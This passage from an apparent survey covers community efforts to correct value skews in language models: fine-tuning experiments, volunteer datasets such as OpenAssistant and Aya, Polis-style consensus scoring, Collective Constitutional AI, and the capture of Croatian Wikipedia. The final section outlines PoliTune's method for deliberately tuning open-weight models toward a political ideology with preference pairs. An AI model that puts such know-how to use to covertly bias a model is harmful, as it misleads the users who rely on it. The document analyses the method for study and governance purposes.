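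Training improved Bielik for all five of its targets but made it worse for some other personas. Before training, the five worst-served personas were all American, and four were under 50. Afterwards, all five were Chinese people over 50, and four were 65 or older. For the least educated elderly Chinese men, the distance rose from about 0.13 to 0.44. The average distance over all 63 personas also rose slightly, by about 0.013.

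Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, was worst at representing Chinese people. Fine-tuning on Chinese answers made it worse for four of its five targets and no better for the fifth, but with only five targets, the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The third model, Google's Gemma3-12B, was not fine-tuned because the researchers ran it through software that gave them no access to its weights. It answered 7 for nearly every persona, which put it at a distance of 0.199 from the Chinese personas, 0.293 from the American ones and 0.306 from the Slovak ones.

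Bielik's answers about religion may have improved for the target American personas simply because training pushed its answers up the scale for everybody. For one of these personas, it had answered 5 about 90% of the time, while the most common human answer was 10, so almost any upward push would help. The same push would make its answers more accurate for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, and less accurate for the Chinese, more than half of whom answer 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele instead take the improvement as evidence that Bielik learned something about Americans from their other answers and applied it to religion. Their own figures make this more complicated explanation doubtful. If the model had learned about Americans in general, the twelve American personas outside the target group should have improved, but six improved and six got worse.

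Qwen's answers for elderly Chinese men also moved up the scale, away from the secular answers that the training was meant to encourage, so two models trained on very different populations shifted in the same direction. This looks more like a tendency to choose higher numbers than knowledge of a culture, and it resembles how models sided with the other party when Liu and colleagues reversed the options. The study's single survey question is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. An easy way to test them would be to ask a question on which a high number means less religious.

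### What a community can do with these methods

Volunteers with a suitable dataset and a rented graphics processor can change a model's answers in an afternoon. Supervised fine-tuning is the most dependable method for changing values because its result depends mainly on the new data and much less on the model's earlier training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is useful for strengthening a position the model already tends to take, but it works poorly for restoring balance.

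The low cost of fine-tuning makes the composition of the data more important, since a group that supplies 30% of the examples may not see its views in 30% of the model's answers. A community can respond by asking for reasoning before each answer, or by increasing the minority's share of the data until the trained model shows the balance it wants. Both approaches require testing the model after training, with the answer options in more than one order and some questions answered in free text. Otherwise the community may mistake a learned preference for the option numbered 4 for a change in values.

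The test also has to include people the correction was not meant for. For Bielik, the average change across all untargeted personas was small and not statistically significant, and the harm to Chinese personas appeared only when the researchers separated the results by country. A community can limit such harm by keeping the correction in a separate LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, and loading it only for the users it was made for. That requires knowing who the user is, or at least letting users choose.

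It is unclear how well these results apply to the strongest open-weight models. The largest model fine-tuned in these experiments was Bielik, with 11 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B is about twenty times that size. A larger model might learn more about a population from the same examples and less about option numbers. But it might also need more data to shift at all, and it would need more hardware than most volunteers have at home.

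## Who takes part in community projects and how their views are combined

Fine-tuning can exaggerate the majority view in its training data, so it matters who supplies the data and in what proportions. In a volunteer project, nobody sets those proportions, because people choose whether to join and how much to contribute. The organisers need a rule for combining thousands of contributions, many of them contradictory, into one dataset. Two large volunteer projects, OpenAssistant and Aya, published enough about their contributors to show how uneven participation can be.

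### OpenAssistant

Companies that pay people to write and rank example answers for chatbots usually keep the results private. In 2023, OpenAssistant, a volunteer project hosted by the non-profit LAION, released a public collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Over 13,500 volunteers worked on it. English and Spanish dominate the dataset, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to publicity. The project began among English-speaking open-source programmers, and then prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted it to their followers.

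The website split the work into small tasks, so that even a volunteer who left after ten minutes had done something useful. One person wrote an opening prompt and three others reviewed it. If it passed, more volunteers wrote replies as the assistant or continued the conversation as the user, and others ranked the replies. Replying as the assistant often took research, so it earned more points on the public leaderboards. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations contained just a prompt, and only 10,968 were complete.

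Kilcher and colleagues write that 89.1% of annotators identify as male and that their median age is 26. These figures appear to come from an optional survey that the organisers announced on the project's Discord server. It drew 270 answers, equal to about 2% of the volunteers, and the gender balance of the rest is unknown. The survey may describe the people who wrote the dataset better than it describes everyone who joined the project, because active contributors were more likely to respond and a few heavy users supplied much of the data. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset probably over-represents the heavy users' values.

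How much the volunteers' own politics influenced the data is less clear. Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to mention at least two common viewpoints when someone asked the assistant for an opinion, and to rank replies by accuracy and helpfulness, not by personal beliefs. Bhatia and colleagues found that this kind of preference data changes a model's values very little. Volunteers who followed the guidelines expressed the organisers' idea of a good assistant more than their own views on abortion or immigration. In a preliminary test, a model trained on the data looked more politically balanced than ChatGPT, although Kilcher and colleagues warn against putting much weight on this result.

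Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT instead of writing their own, so any values in those answers came from OpenAI's training and not from the community. The organisers banned the volunteers they caught, deleted their contributions, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but they expected some copied answers to remain.

### Aya

The organisers of Aya, a project led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wanted fluent speakers of as many languages as possible, whether or not they knew anything about AI. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. India had the most, with 346, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each.

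Minor technical decisions affected who could join Aya. At first, volunteers had to log in with a Discord account, but Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries, so the organisers added Google accounts. They also made the site work on phones, which 46% of users relied on. Because the registration form asked about age and gender, Aya's demographic figures are better than OpenAssistant's. About 68% of users identified as male and 29% as female, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

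Volunteers wrote questions and answers in their own languages or improved existing ones. The finished dataset has 204,114 of these pairs in 65 languages, but the number of pairs in a language depends little on how many people speak it. Malagasy has the most, with 14,597, and Kurdish has the fewest, with 79, although each has tens of millions of speakers. Wolof was not on the original list of 101 languages but was added because enough people contributed. Some listed languages never reached the minimum of 50 contributions.

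The imbalance within languages is more worrying. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each. A model that learns to answer in Zulu from Aya is learning from one person, whose opinions may not be typical of Zulu speakers. Aya relied on volunteers who spoke the same language to check each other's work, so a sole contributor had nobody to check theirs. Even dedicated volunteers needed checking. One person who made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic misunderstood the format, using an extract from a text as the "question" and its continuation as the "answer".

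When a project simply pools its examples, a person's influence depends on how much they write. If 99 volunteers write 10 examples each and one writes 1,000, that one person supplies about half the data. A community can limit this by capping each person's contributions or giving less weight in training to examples from people who contribute a lot. Neither method would have helped with Sindhi, because the project could only represent more people by recruiting them.

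### A smaller dataset about gender

In *Fine-Tuning as Repair?* (2026), Dal Molin and Rowe worked on gender bias in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. They curated a dataset with 65 participants, fine-tuned the model on it, and had another 19 participants evaluate the fine-tuned model by interacting with it. Dal Molin describes what is apparently the same dataset in *Emerging realities and imaginaries in a participatory fine-tuning dataset*. It has only 105 prompt-response pairs, and the responses are short stories that show what participants thought a well-aligned model should write about gender.

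OpenAssistant told volunteers to set their beliefs aside, whereas Dal Molin and Rowe's project asked participants for theirs. Its examples are therefore much more relevant to a value skew, even though there are so few. Dal Molin and Rowe present the work as a proof of concept, and their main claim is that fine-tuning can be a form of "repair" if it rests on care, consent and agency. That claim is about how to treat participants, and it does not show that the model became less biased.

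Using separate evaluators was sensible because people who wrote a dataset may favor the model trained on it. But the results depend heavily on who the 19 evaluators were. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), some participants found chatbot responses stereotypical or offensive while others found the same responses neutral or appropriate, and these perceptions varied with gender identity.

### Merging rankings by majority

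OpenAssistant could pool its written replies, but its organisers wanted a single ranking of the replies to each prompt. They collected rankings from at least three volunteers per prompt and merged them with a voting method called ranked pairs.

Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C, and a third volunteer ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two of the three prefer A to B. The method starts with the preferences with the most support and works down to those with the least, skipping any that would create a circle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. There is no circle here, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

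The merged ranking contains no trace of the third volunteer's preference for B. That is fine if the question is which reply has the facts right, since the odd one out is probably mistaken. On a question of values, the disagreement is part of what the community wanted to record. Suppose that 30% of volunteers prefer reply B to reply A on some moral question, and that three random volunteers compare them. B wins only if at least two of the three prefer it, which happens with probability

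3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

So over many such questions, the view of a 30% minority wins 22% of the merged comparisons. With five volunteers per comparison, the figure falls to 16%. If the organisers keep only the winner, collecting more opinions per comparison therefore makes the minority's view rarer. Training can then amplify the majority again.

A community can avoid the first loss by keeping every volunteer's comparison as a separate training example, so that 30% of the pairs favour B. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the method of combining raters' disagreements, the rating scale and the training method as technical choices that affect which values a model learns. These choices influence whose views prevail, much as an electoral system does, though volunteers tend to think of them as routine.

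### Group-aware consensus

If the same people are in the minority on every question, a majority vote can shut them out completely. Group-aware consensus, a scoring rule from Polis, makes this harder. Polis is an open-source website where participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Taiwan's government used Polis when deciding how to regulate Uber.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software first sorts participants into opinion groups. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills in missing votes with the statement's average. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes vary most. These become the axes of a map, on which people who vote alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the participants into two to five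 groups. The groups come entirely from the votes, so nobody has to declare a party or religion.

For each statement, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates together:

estimate for a group = (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

score = estimate for group 1 × estimate for group 2 × …

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted and keep it from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single vote. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

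Suppose group A has 80 people and group B has 20, and everyone votes. If 76 people in A and 4 in B agree with a statement, it has 80% support and easily wins a majority vote. The estimates are 0.94 (77/82) for group A and 0.23 (5/22) for group B, so the score is only 0.21. The table compares this statement with two others.

| Agree in group A (80 people) | Agree in group B (20 people) | Overall support | Group-aware score |
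|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.21 |
| 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |
| 72 | 18 | 90% | 0.77 |

The statement with 70% support in both groups scores more than twice as high as the one with 80% support overall. This is deliberate. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, even one small group that unites against a statement can keep the statement's score low.

Someone has to choose the score a rule needs to pass, and a reasonable cut-off depends on how many groups the software finds. Ignoring the small correction, 80% support in every group gives a score of 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five. If a community fixes its cut-off in advance, its rules could become much harder to pass because the clustering algorithm finds one more group.

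The measure can also favour lopsided support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 70 people in one group and 30 in the other, where two statements each have 60 approvals. For the first statement, 60% of each group approves, so the product of the approval rates is 0.36. For the second, everyone in the small group approves but only 30 of the 70 in the large group do, so the product is 0.43. The second statement ranks higher even though most of the large group does not approve of it. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it would rank the first statement higher.

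Blair and colleagues make the more basic objection that Polis considers only one way of dividing people into groups. This matters a great deal in a community as male as OpenAssistant's survey respondents. Suppose the software finds two opinion groups that differ over free speech, each with 45 men and 5 women. A statement that every man supports and every woman opposes gets 46/52 in each group, for a score of 0.78, and the software would report a broad consensus.

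As a remedy, Blair and colleagues propose using every other statement as a dividing line. For each one, they split the participants into those who approve of it and those who do not, measure how well the statement being scored bridges the two sides, and average the results. In tests on a French presidential election and on Polis data, their measures were less affected by missing votes than the Polis method, which is useful because most participants vote on only a fraction of the statements. But the approach does not completely solve the problem in the example, because if the women's disagreement shows up in only one or two statements out of hundreds, an average over all of them will barely reflect it.

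### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, used group-aware consensus to train a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, but here a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot on a modified version of Polis and voted on each other's proposals.

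Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable, but it meant that participants never voted on any rule about reporting illegal activity, a question many people care about. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or no more than about 140 per surviving statement on average, so most participants never saw most of the statements.

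Polis found two opinion groups. To choose a cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic already used, then accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable in length. That is good experimental design, but it doesn't help determine how much agreement a rule should have.

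With two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, a statement passes only if about 72% or more of each group agrees, since the other group's estimate can never exceed 1. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. That description of the voting is too simple, because a bare majority could not pass a statement. But the objection does apply to people who do not form an opinion group of their own, because the rule allows more than a quarter of a group to be overruled.

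The researchers then trained two models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges pairs of answers against written principles and its judgements replace human rankings as training data. This training changes the model's weights. The only difference was that one model used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's constitution emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Anthropic's model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a difference that was only just statistically significant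 and is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

When Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys, the publicly trained model matched every political group less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. They think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. If so, the model was impartial, roughly as the participants had asked, but a community that measured success only by value skew would count this as a failure.

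This suggests that communities need to separate what their members believe from how their members want the model to behave, which are easy to confuse. OpenAssistant decided how the model should behave in its guidelines for volunteers, while Huang and colleagues put the question to a vote. Neither project tried to reproduce its participants' opinions. Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether the model followed its constitution, and no rule for what it should do when two principles conflict.

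### Asking for values instead of rules

The Meaning Alignment Institute tried another way of finding common ground, with a grant from OpenAI. In *OpenAI x DFT*, 500 paid Americans each discussed a difficult question with a chatbot, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asked about the reasons behind each person's answer and wrote a short description of the underlying value. Participants then read stories, written by a language model, about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes and few disagreed, the organisers recorded the second value as wiser than the first. They call the resulting network of values a moral graph.

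Of the 71 comparisons with enough votes, the organisers dropped only two because participants disagreed about the direction. They take this as evidence that Democrats and Republicans share more values than it seems, but the method could also have produced the agreement. In one story, a parent who used to focus on discipline realises that encouraging curiosity covers everything they need. Someone who has just read that is unlikely to answer that the parent has become less wise. The participants also had not seen a model trained on the graph, as the organisers acknowledge. People who agree about values may still disagree about a model's actual answers on abortion.

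### Constitutions without training

CIP later adapted the constitutional method for any community with access to an open-weight model. CIP's *Community Models* describes work with three communities: Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, Nigerian digital influencers, and the Second Life Project, whose members are returning to society after long prison sentences. Each community proposed principles on Polis, voted on them, and kept those with high support in every opinion group.

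This system steers the model's answers at run time, whereas Collective Constitutional AI changes the model's weights. For each question, the model consults the constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles, and revises it before the user sees it. A community can amend a principle and see the effect the same day, without collecting training data. The system also avoids the side effects that fine-tuning has on other populations. But each answer takes several steps of computation, and anyone who runs the same model without the constitution gets its original behaviour, including the value skew.

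It is also uncertain how much instructions can change a model's behavior. When Wedgwood and colleagues named a country in the prompt, most of the gap between the models' answers and the country's survey responses remained. A constitution may well work better, because it gives much more detailed guidance than a country's name and is mainly about conduct. CIP does not report measurements that would show whether it does.

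All three communities finished their constitutions and deployed a model, but few of their members kept using it. CIP gives no usage figures but reports several reasons. Most people use a chatbot alone for their own tasks, and they can usually get what they want by asking a leading commercial model more carefully. Participants also found it much easier to agree on abstractions such as "be respectful" than to say what an existing model did wrong. Huang and colleagues' participants had agreed just as readily, with a gap of 75 percentage points between the shares who agreed and disagreed on the median statement. High consensus is less impressive if hardly anybody would reject the statements.

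### What participation is good for

The best argument for participation comes from the Second Life Project. Its members pointed out that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so standard advice can put a former prisoner at risk. In their constitution, they told the model to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts were unlikely to have identified this need. It did not test this with a panel of experts, and a good parole lawyer might have identified it, but a company's safety team may well have missed it.

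This success owes little to representativeness. A project needs only one person who knows that a piece of advice is dangerous, and self-selection may even help, because people who have suffered from a problem have a reason to volunteer. The vote matters afterwards, when the others decide whether to accept the point. Most people in a group of former prisoners will recognise the danger at once, whereas in a random sample of Americans the same proposal might attract many passes, each of which lowers its score. Small communities with a shared experience therefore look like a better source of such knowledge than large, balanced panels.

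Self-selection is a much bigger problem when a project claims to speak for a population. OpenAssistant's data cannot show what Spanish speakers in general think, and Aya's one Sindhi contributor cannot represent Pakistan's Sindhi speakers. Open recruitment also makes a project vulnerable to takeover by insiders. The obvious alternative is a random sample. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* notes that a good random sample is likely to be more representative than a vote with low turnout, but that most of the people it represents take no part and probably do not know it exists. They may not accept the result. Volunteer projects also need people to maintain the model, and those recruited for a twenty-minute survey will not be there next year to do it.

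Companies' own methods also have problems with representation. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that every attempt to align a model has a narrow target, and cites OpenAI researchers who admitted that their model reflected their own preferences and those of the people they had hired to label data. Self-selected volunteers should be compared with these employees and contractors, who are also self-selected. Volunteers compare reasonably well if they know something the employees do not, but rather badly if they too are young men who like programming.

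Low use is harder to excuse, because a corrected model has no effect if nobody uses it. CIP concludes that communities should concentrate on systems that affect many people and that no individual can adjust, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage software. This seems right, although a school district is unlikely to hand such a decision to volunteers without asking who they are and how they voted. CIP also recommends starting with specific questions that existing models get wrong. A community that plans to fine-tune can use some of these failures as training examples and hold back the rest to test whether training worked.

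## How a small group can take over a community

Even a well-designed vote has little effect if the people who run the project can ignore the result. Someone has to hold the passwords, approve the dataset and upload the finished model, and in a volunteer project these jobs easily end up with whoever arrived first and did the work. This becomes capture only when those people use their position for their own ends and the other members can no longer stop or replace them.

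### The iron law of oligarchy

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Robert Michels tried to explain why democratic political parties became less democratic as they grew. He argued that a large organisation comes to depend on a small group of professional leaders, who gain a monopoly over how it makes decisions. These leaders then develop interests of their own, and the organisation's goals shift away from what its members want. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. He still considered leadership "a necessary phenomenon in every form of social life", in a passage that Reagle quotes in *The Iron Law of Oligarchy*.

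Online volunteers might escape this law, because a wiki, a website that its readers can edit, can have any number of administrators at no extra cost. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested whether wikis do escape it. They used data from Wikia, a company that hosts wikis on subjects from video games to the city of Seattle. They took the top 1% of its 76,473 wikis by number of contributors and excluded some with corrupted data, which left 683. The records covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

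Shaw and Hill predicted that as more people contributed to a wiki, it would become less likely to appoint new administrators, who can delete pages and block users. They also predicted that administrators would make more of the edits to the pages that set the wiki's rules, and would undo more of the edits made by experienced members. The last prediction was meant to test whether leaders' interests had diverged from the members'. Administrators often undo spam and vandalism, so Shaw and Hill counted only the edits of people who had made at least five lasting contributions and had no more than a quarter of their work undone.

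The model for the first prediction has this form, with one observation for each wiki in each week:

log odds of a new administrator = b − 0.210 × ln(contributors) + other terms

Here b is a baseline for each wiki, and "contributors" means all registered accounts that have ever edited it. The other terms control for the wiki's age, its number of pages and administrators, and that week's numbers of editors and edits. When the number of contributors grows about 2.7 times, ln(contributors) rises by one and the odds of a new administrator are multiplied by 0.81 (e^−0.210). The other two models are similar, but they predict the logarithm of a weekly number of edits and control for the total number of edits of the relevant kind. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the effect of doubling the number of contributors.

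| Weekly outcome | Coefficient | Effect of twice as many contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new administrator | −0.210 | −14% |
| Administrators' edits to rule-making pages | +0.025 | +1.7% |
| Experienced members' edits undone by administrators | +0.045 | +3.2% |

All three effects are statistically significant and in the direction Michels would expect, but the last two are tiny. Shaw and Hill write that a 1% increase in contributors goes with increases of 3% and 5% in these outcomes. Their coefficients imply increases of about 0.03% and 0.05%, and the number of contributors would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 to produce the percentages they give. They acknowledge that, for a typical wiki, the effects amount to fractions of an edit per week.

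The effect on new administrators is larger, but it is a comparison between two equally busy wikis, one of which has had more contributors over time. This is because the model holds the current week's activity constant and includes people who have left in its count of contributors. If a wiki's contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all double, the same coefficients imply that the odds of a new administrator rise by about 10%. Growing wikis therefore still add administrators, but their leadership grows much more slowly than their membership.

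Oligarchy looks more like a tendency here than an iron law. Konieczny, who studied how Wikipedia makes decisions, found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy there, and Shaw and Hill saw some wikis that were more democratic than the rest. A small, fixed leadership may also do no harm. Seattle's wiki appointed no administrators after late 2005, yet its existing ones undid fewer edits by experienced members over time. An example of real capture would be a community whose leaders used their position against its purpose.

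### Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia writes most of its own rules and chooses its own administrators. Between about 2011 and 2020, a small group controlled the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right accounts of history. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed editors to work out how this happened.

The edition began in 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, the new administrators' leader was practically the only active "bureaucrat" (a user who can appoint and remove administrators), and newcomers could rise only through personal ties to his circle.

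Another administrator in this group later set up private channels on chat services such as Discord and Telegram, where members settled their positions before presenting them on the site as if each had reached them independently. He also installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can see technical data such as the internet addresses behind accounts and use it to catch people who secretly operate several. The group used fake accounts to rig elections, so it now controlled the investigation of its own offences. One of the two checkusers eventually fabricated data.

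With nobody left to restrain them, the administrators used the rules against their critics. They cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another editor had edits on LGBT subjects repeatedly deleted over technicalities of language and style. Many editors gave up and left. The article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime during the Second World War, came to call it a "collection and labor camp". It gave low death tolls from known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates.

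Editors were complaining about this by about 2007 and the press by 2010, as Smallbones (2021) recounts in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. In 2013, Croatia's education minister told students to avoid the site. Editors who wanted outside help had to use a "request for comment", an open discussion among volunteers from all editions, and for years these discussions failed to fix the problem. In November 2020, one of them finally led to the leading administrator being banned from every Wikimedia project.

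The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that supports Wikipedia, then commissioned an outside expert to investigate. The expert's report, published in June 2021, described the group as apparently made up of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Volunteers had voted for the ban seven months before the report appeared, although The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the Foundation with it.

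Recovering the project took longer than banning the administrators. Editors came back and rewrote articles, but the expert warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and retake the project. One of the new administrators told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism left little time to write rules, and in October 2022 the edition's blocking policy was still a proposal. The problem is now largely fixed, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, a summary by the same researchers.

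### Why Serbian Wikipedia escaped

The Foundation's expert put much of the blame on the decision to have separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions, even though their speakers understand each other. Editors could sort themselves by nation and politics, so each edition lost the diversity that normally keeps editors honest when they argue. Kharazian and colleagues reply that this explanation is incomplete, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions were separate too and nobody took them over. They suggest that capture becomes likely when three conditions occur together.

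One condition for a takeover is that the project is worth controlling. About 4 million devices a month access the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, and about as many access the Serbian one, compared with 2 million for an older, shared Serbo-Croatian edition and 1 million for the Bosnian one. The Croatian and Serbian editions also each represented a nation, which made them attractive to anyone who wanted to promote a nationalist story. By contrast, one editor described the Serbo-Croatian edition as a place for outcasts.

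Another condition is a closed leadership, which Serbian Wikipedia avoided. One of its founders recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat, so no clique could decide who else joined the leadership. The edition's editors were also politically mixed, and no faction became dominant.

The remaining condition is informal, personal rule. In June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page about administrators still described no procedure for removing them. One Croatian editor compared the old administrators to medieval lords, who had nothing to fear except an argument with another lord. Serbian Wikipedia had written procedures for electing and removing administrators, and limits on when they could block people. Voters needed an account that had been active for at least three months and had a certain number of recent edits, which made fake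 accounts less useful. There was also a local association, Wikimedia Serbia, whose public work made a quiet takeover harder.

This account is plausible, but it rests on 15 interviews. Five were with people who mainly edited the Croatian edition and four with people who mainly edited the Serbian one. The researchers are not fluent in either language, so they conducted the interviews in English. Two former administrators who reportedly played key roles in the capture did not reply. Everyone interviewed also knew the outcome, which makes it easy to see the early differences as decisive.

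Even with perfect interviews, comparing two cases cannot show which condition mattered. Serbian Wikipedia had more open leadership and better rules than Croatian Wikipedia, but it also had more active editors, with an average of 318 a month to Croatian Wikipedia's 181. Any of these differences might have protected it from capture. People who have captured a project also have no reason to write a procedure for removing themselves, so the rules Croatian Wikipedia lacked in 2021 may be missing as a result of the capture as much as a cause of it. Serbian Wikipedia's early promotion policy is better evidence because it came first.

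More cases would help test the theory. Editors have described similar private coordination and abuse of blocking on Azerbaijani Wikipedia, and in 2021 the Foundation banned several administrators of Chinese Wikipedia over what it called infiltration. Comparing these editions with others that had closed leaderships but stayed healthy would be a much stronger test.

### What would be different in a model project

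If Kharazian and colleagues are right, projects that correct value skews are at greater risk of capture than most. Croatian Wikipedia was an attractive target because it offered both an audience and a cause. A project that promises to make a popular model reflect the values of a nation or a religion offers both too, whereas one that improves a model's arithmetic offers only an audience.

Leadership is also more concentrated from the start in a model project than on a wiki. Thousands of people can publish changes to a wiki directly, and an administrator who objects has to undo them. Thousands may contribute examples to a model, but nothing reaches users until someone with access trains the model and uploads the result to its repository, the online folder from which people download its weights. One account usually controls each repository, and the person who pays for the graphics processor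 may have more power than any elected committee. A leader can overrule the members by leaving their examples out of the training data, without blocking anyone or rigging a vote.

The members may not notice a new bias in the model. Anyone who opened the Jasenovac article could read the words "labor camp", and the page's history showed who had added them. But a new set of weights contains billions of numbers, and almost all of them may have changed for innocent reasons. To find a bias, members have to ask the model the right questions, often enough to distinguish a real change from the effect of rewording. They can inspect the training data if the project publishes it, but they have to trust that the leader used that data, and in the stated proportions. The experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that changing the proportions can be enough to shift a model's answers heavily towards one side.

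However, members of an open-weight project can fork the model, that is, copy it and develop it separately. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this, subject to the licence, and can start from a version that predates the takeover. The project's leaders cannot stop people from using that copy. This limits what a small group can gain by taking over, and the threat of a fork may persuade leaders to compromise.

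Forking does less to protect the original community, as the Croatian case illustrates. Editors who were tired of nationalist disputes could already go to the Serbo-Croatian edition, and some did. Readers mostly stayed, because search engines favoured the national editions and few people knew the Serbo-Croatian one existed. Someone who forks a model likewise gets the weights but not the name, the links or the users. The fork also needs people to maintain it and hardware to train it, and it may lack the original data.

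Exit also weakens the opposition that remains. Suppose a project has 100 members, of whom 60 support the leaders and 40 oppose them. If 30 opponents leave to start a fork, the leaders' support among the remaining 70 members rises from 60% to 86%. The 10 remaining opponents have almost no chance of voting the leaders out, and if all members contribute equally to the next round of training data, that data will also be far more one-sided. Shaw and Hill mention earlier research on voluntary associations suggesting that easy exit favours less democratic government. The same seems likely here, since dissatisfied members who can easily leave have little reason to work on reforming the rules.

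### Concentration in the open-model ecosystem

If small groups tend to accumulate power, that might show in who makes the models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, from June 2020 to August 2025. The data covers 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators. Market shares count only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to reduce the effect of old software that fetches the same model automatically.

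Measured by downloads, the ecosystem has become less concentrated. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. Developers outside the top 20 have since increased their share of downloads from about 20% to more than half. Much of that growth came from unaffiliated individuals and online communities, including some that mainly repackage other people's models.

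By contrast, people building on open language models have shifted heavily toward one company's models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the variants derived from them, excluding simple repackaging. Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 1% of new variants in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's February figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but its share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

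More people publish variants than before, but most language-model variants now start from Alibaba's Qwen models, so a large part of the ecosystem starts with any value skew in Qwen. A community can change that skew by fine-tuning, and Alibaba cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. But the community has no say in what Alibaba trains next or whether it releases the weights, and it cannot fork a model that has not been released.

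Dependence on a supplier such as Qwen is a different problem from capture. Michels's law concerns leaders who gain control of an organisation that belongs to its members, and Qwen never belonged to the community's members. Download counts also cannot show whether anyone has captured a volunteer project, since a captured repository may be as popular as it was before. Croatian Wikipedia, for example, kept its readers throughout its capture.

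Longpre and colleagues also found that models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Without the data, a model has no equivalent of a wiki's edit history, and members who suspect a takeover have much less to examine.

### Giving a model an ideology on purpose

A small team can easily tune a model deliberately to a political position. In 2024, *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda) described a method for moving an open-weight model to the left or the right. The team started with posts from Truth Social, a conservative social network, or from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. A large Llama model discarded posts that were irrelevant or did not fit the chosen ideology. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction that the post might answer, along with one reply that fitted the ideology and one that opposed it.

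These pairs became training data for direct preference optimisation. In one right-leaning example, the instruction is a question about how the model checks its sources on geopolitical history. The preferred reply names Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one names the *New York Times* and the BBC. Agiza and colleagues then trained small adapters for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and report that the method worked on both.

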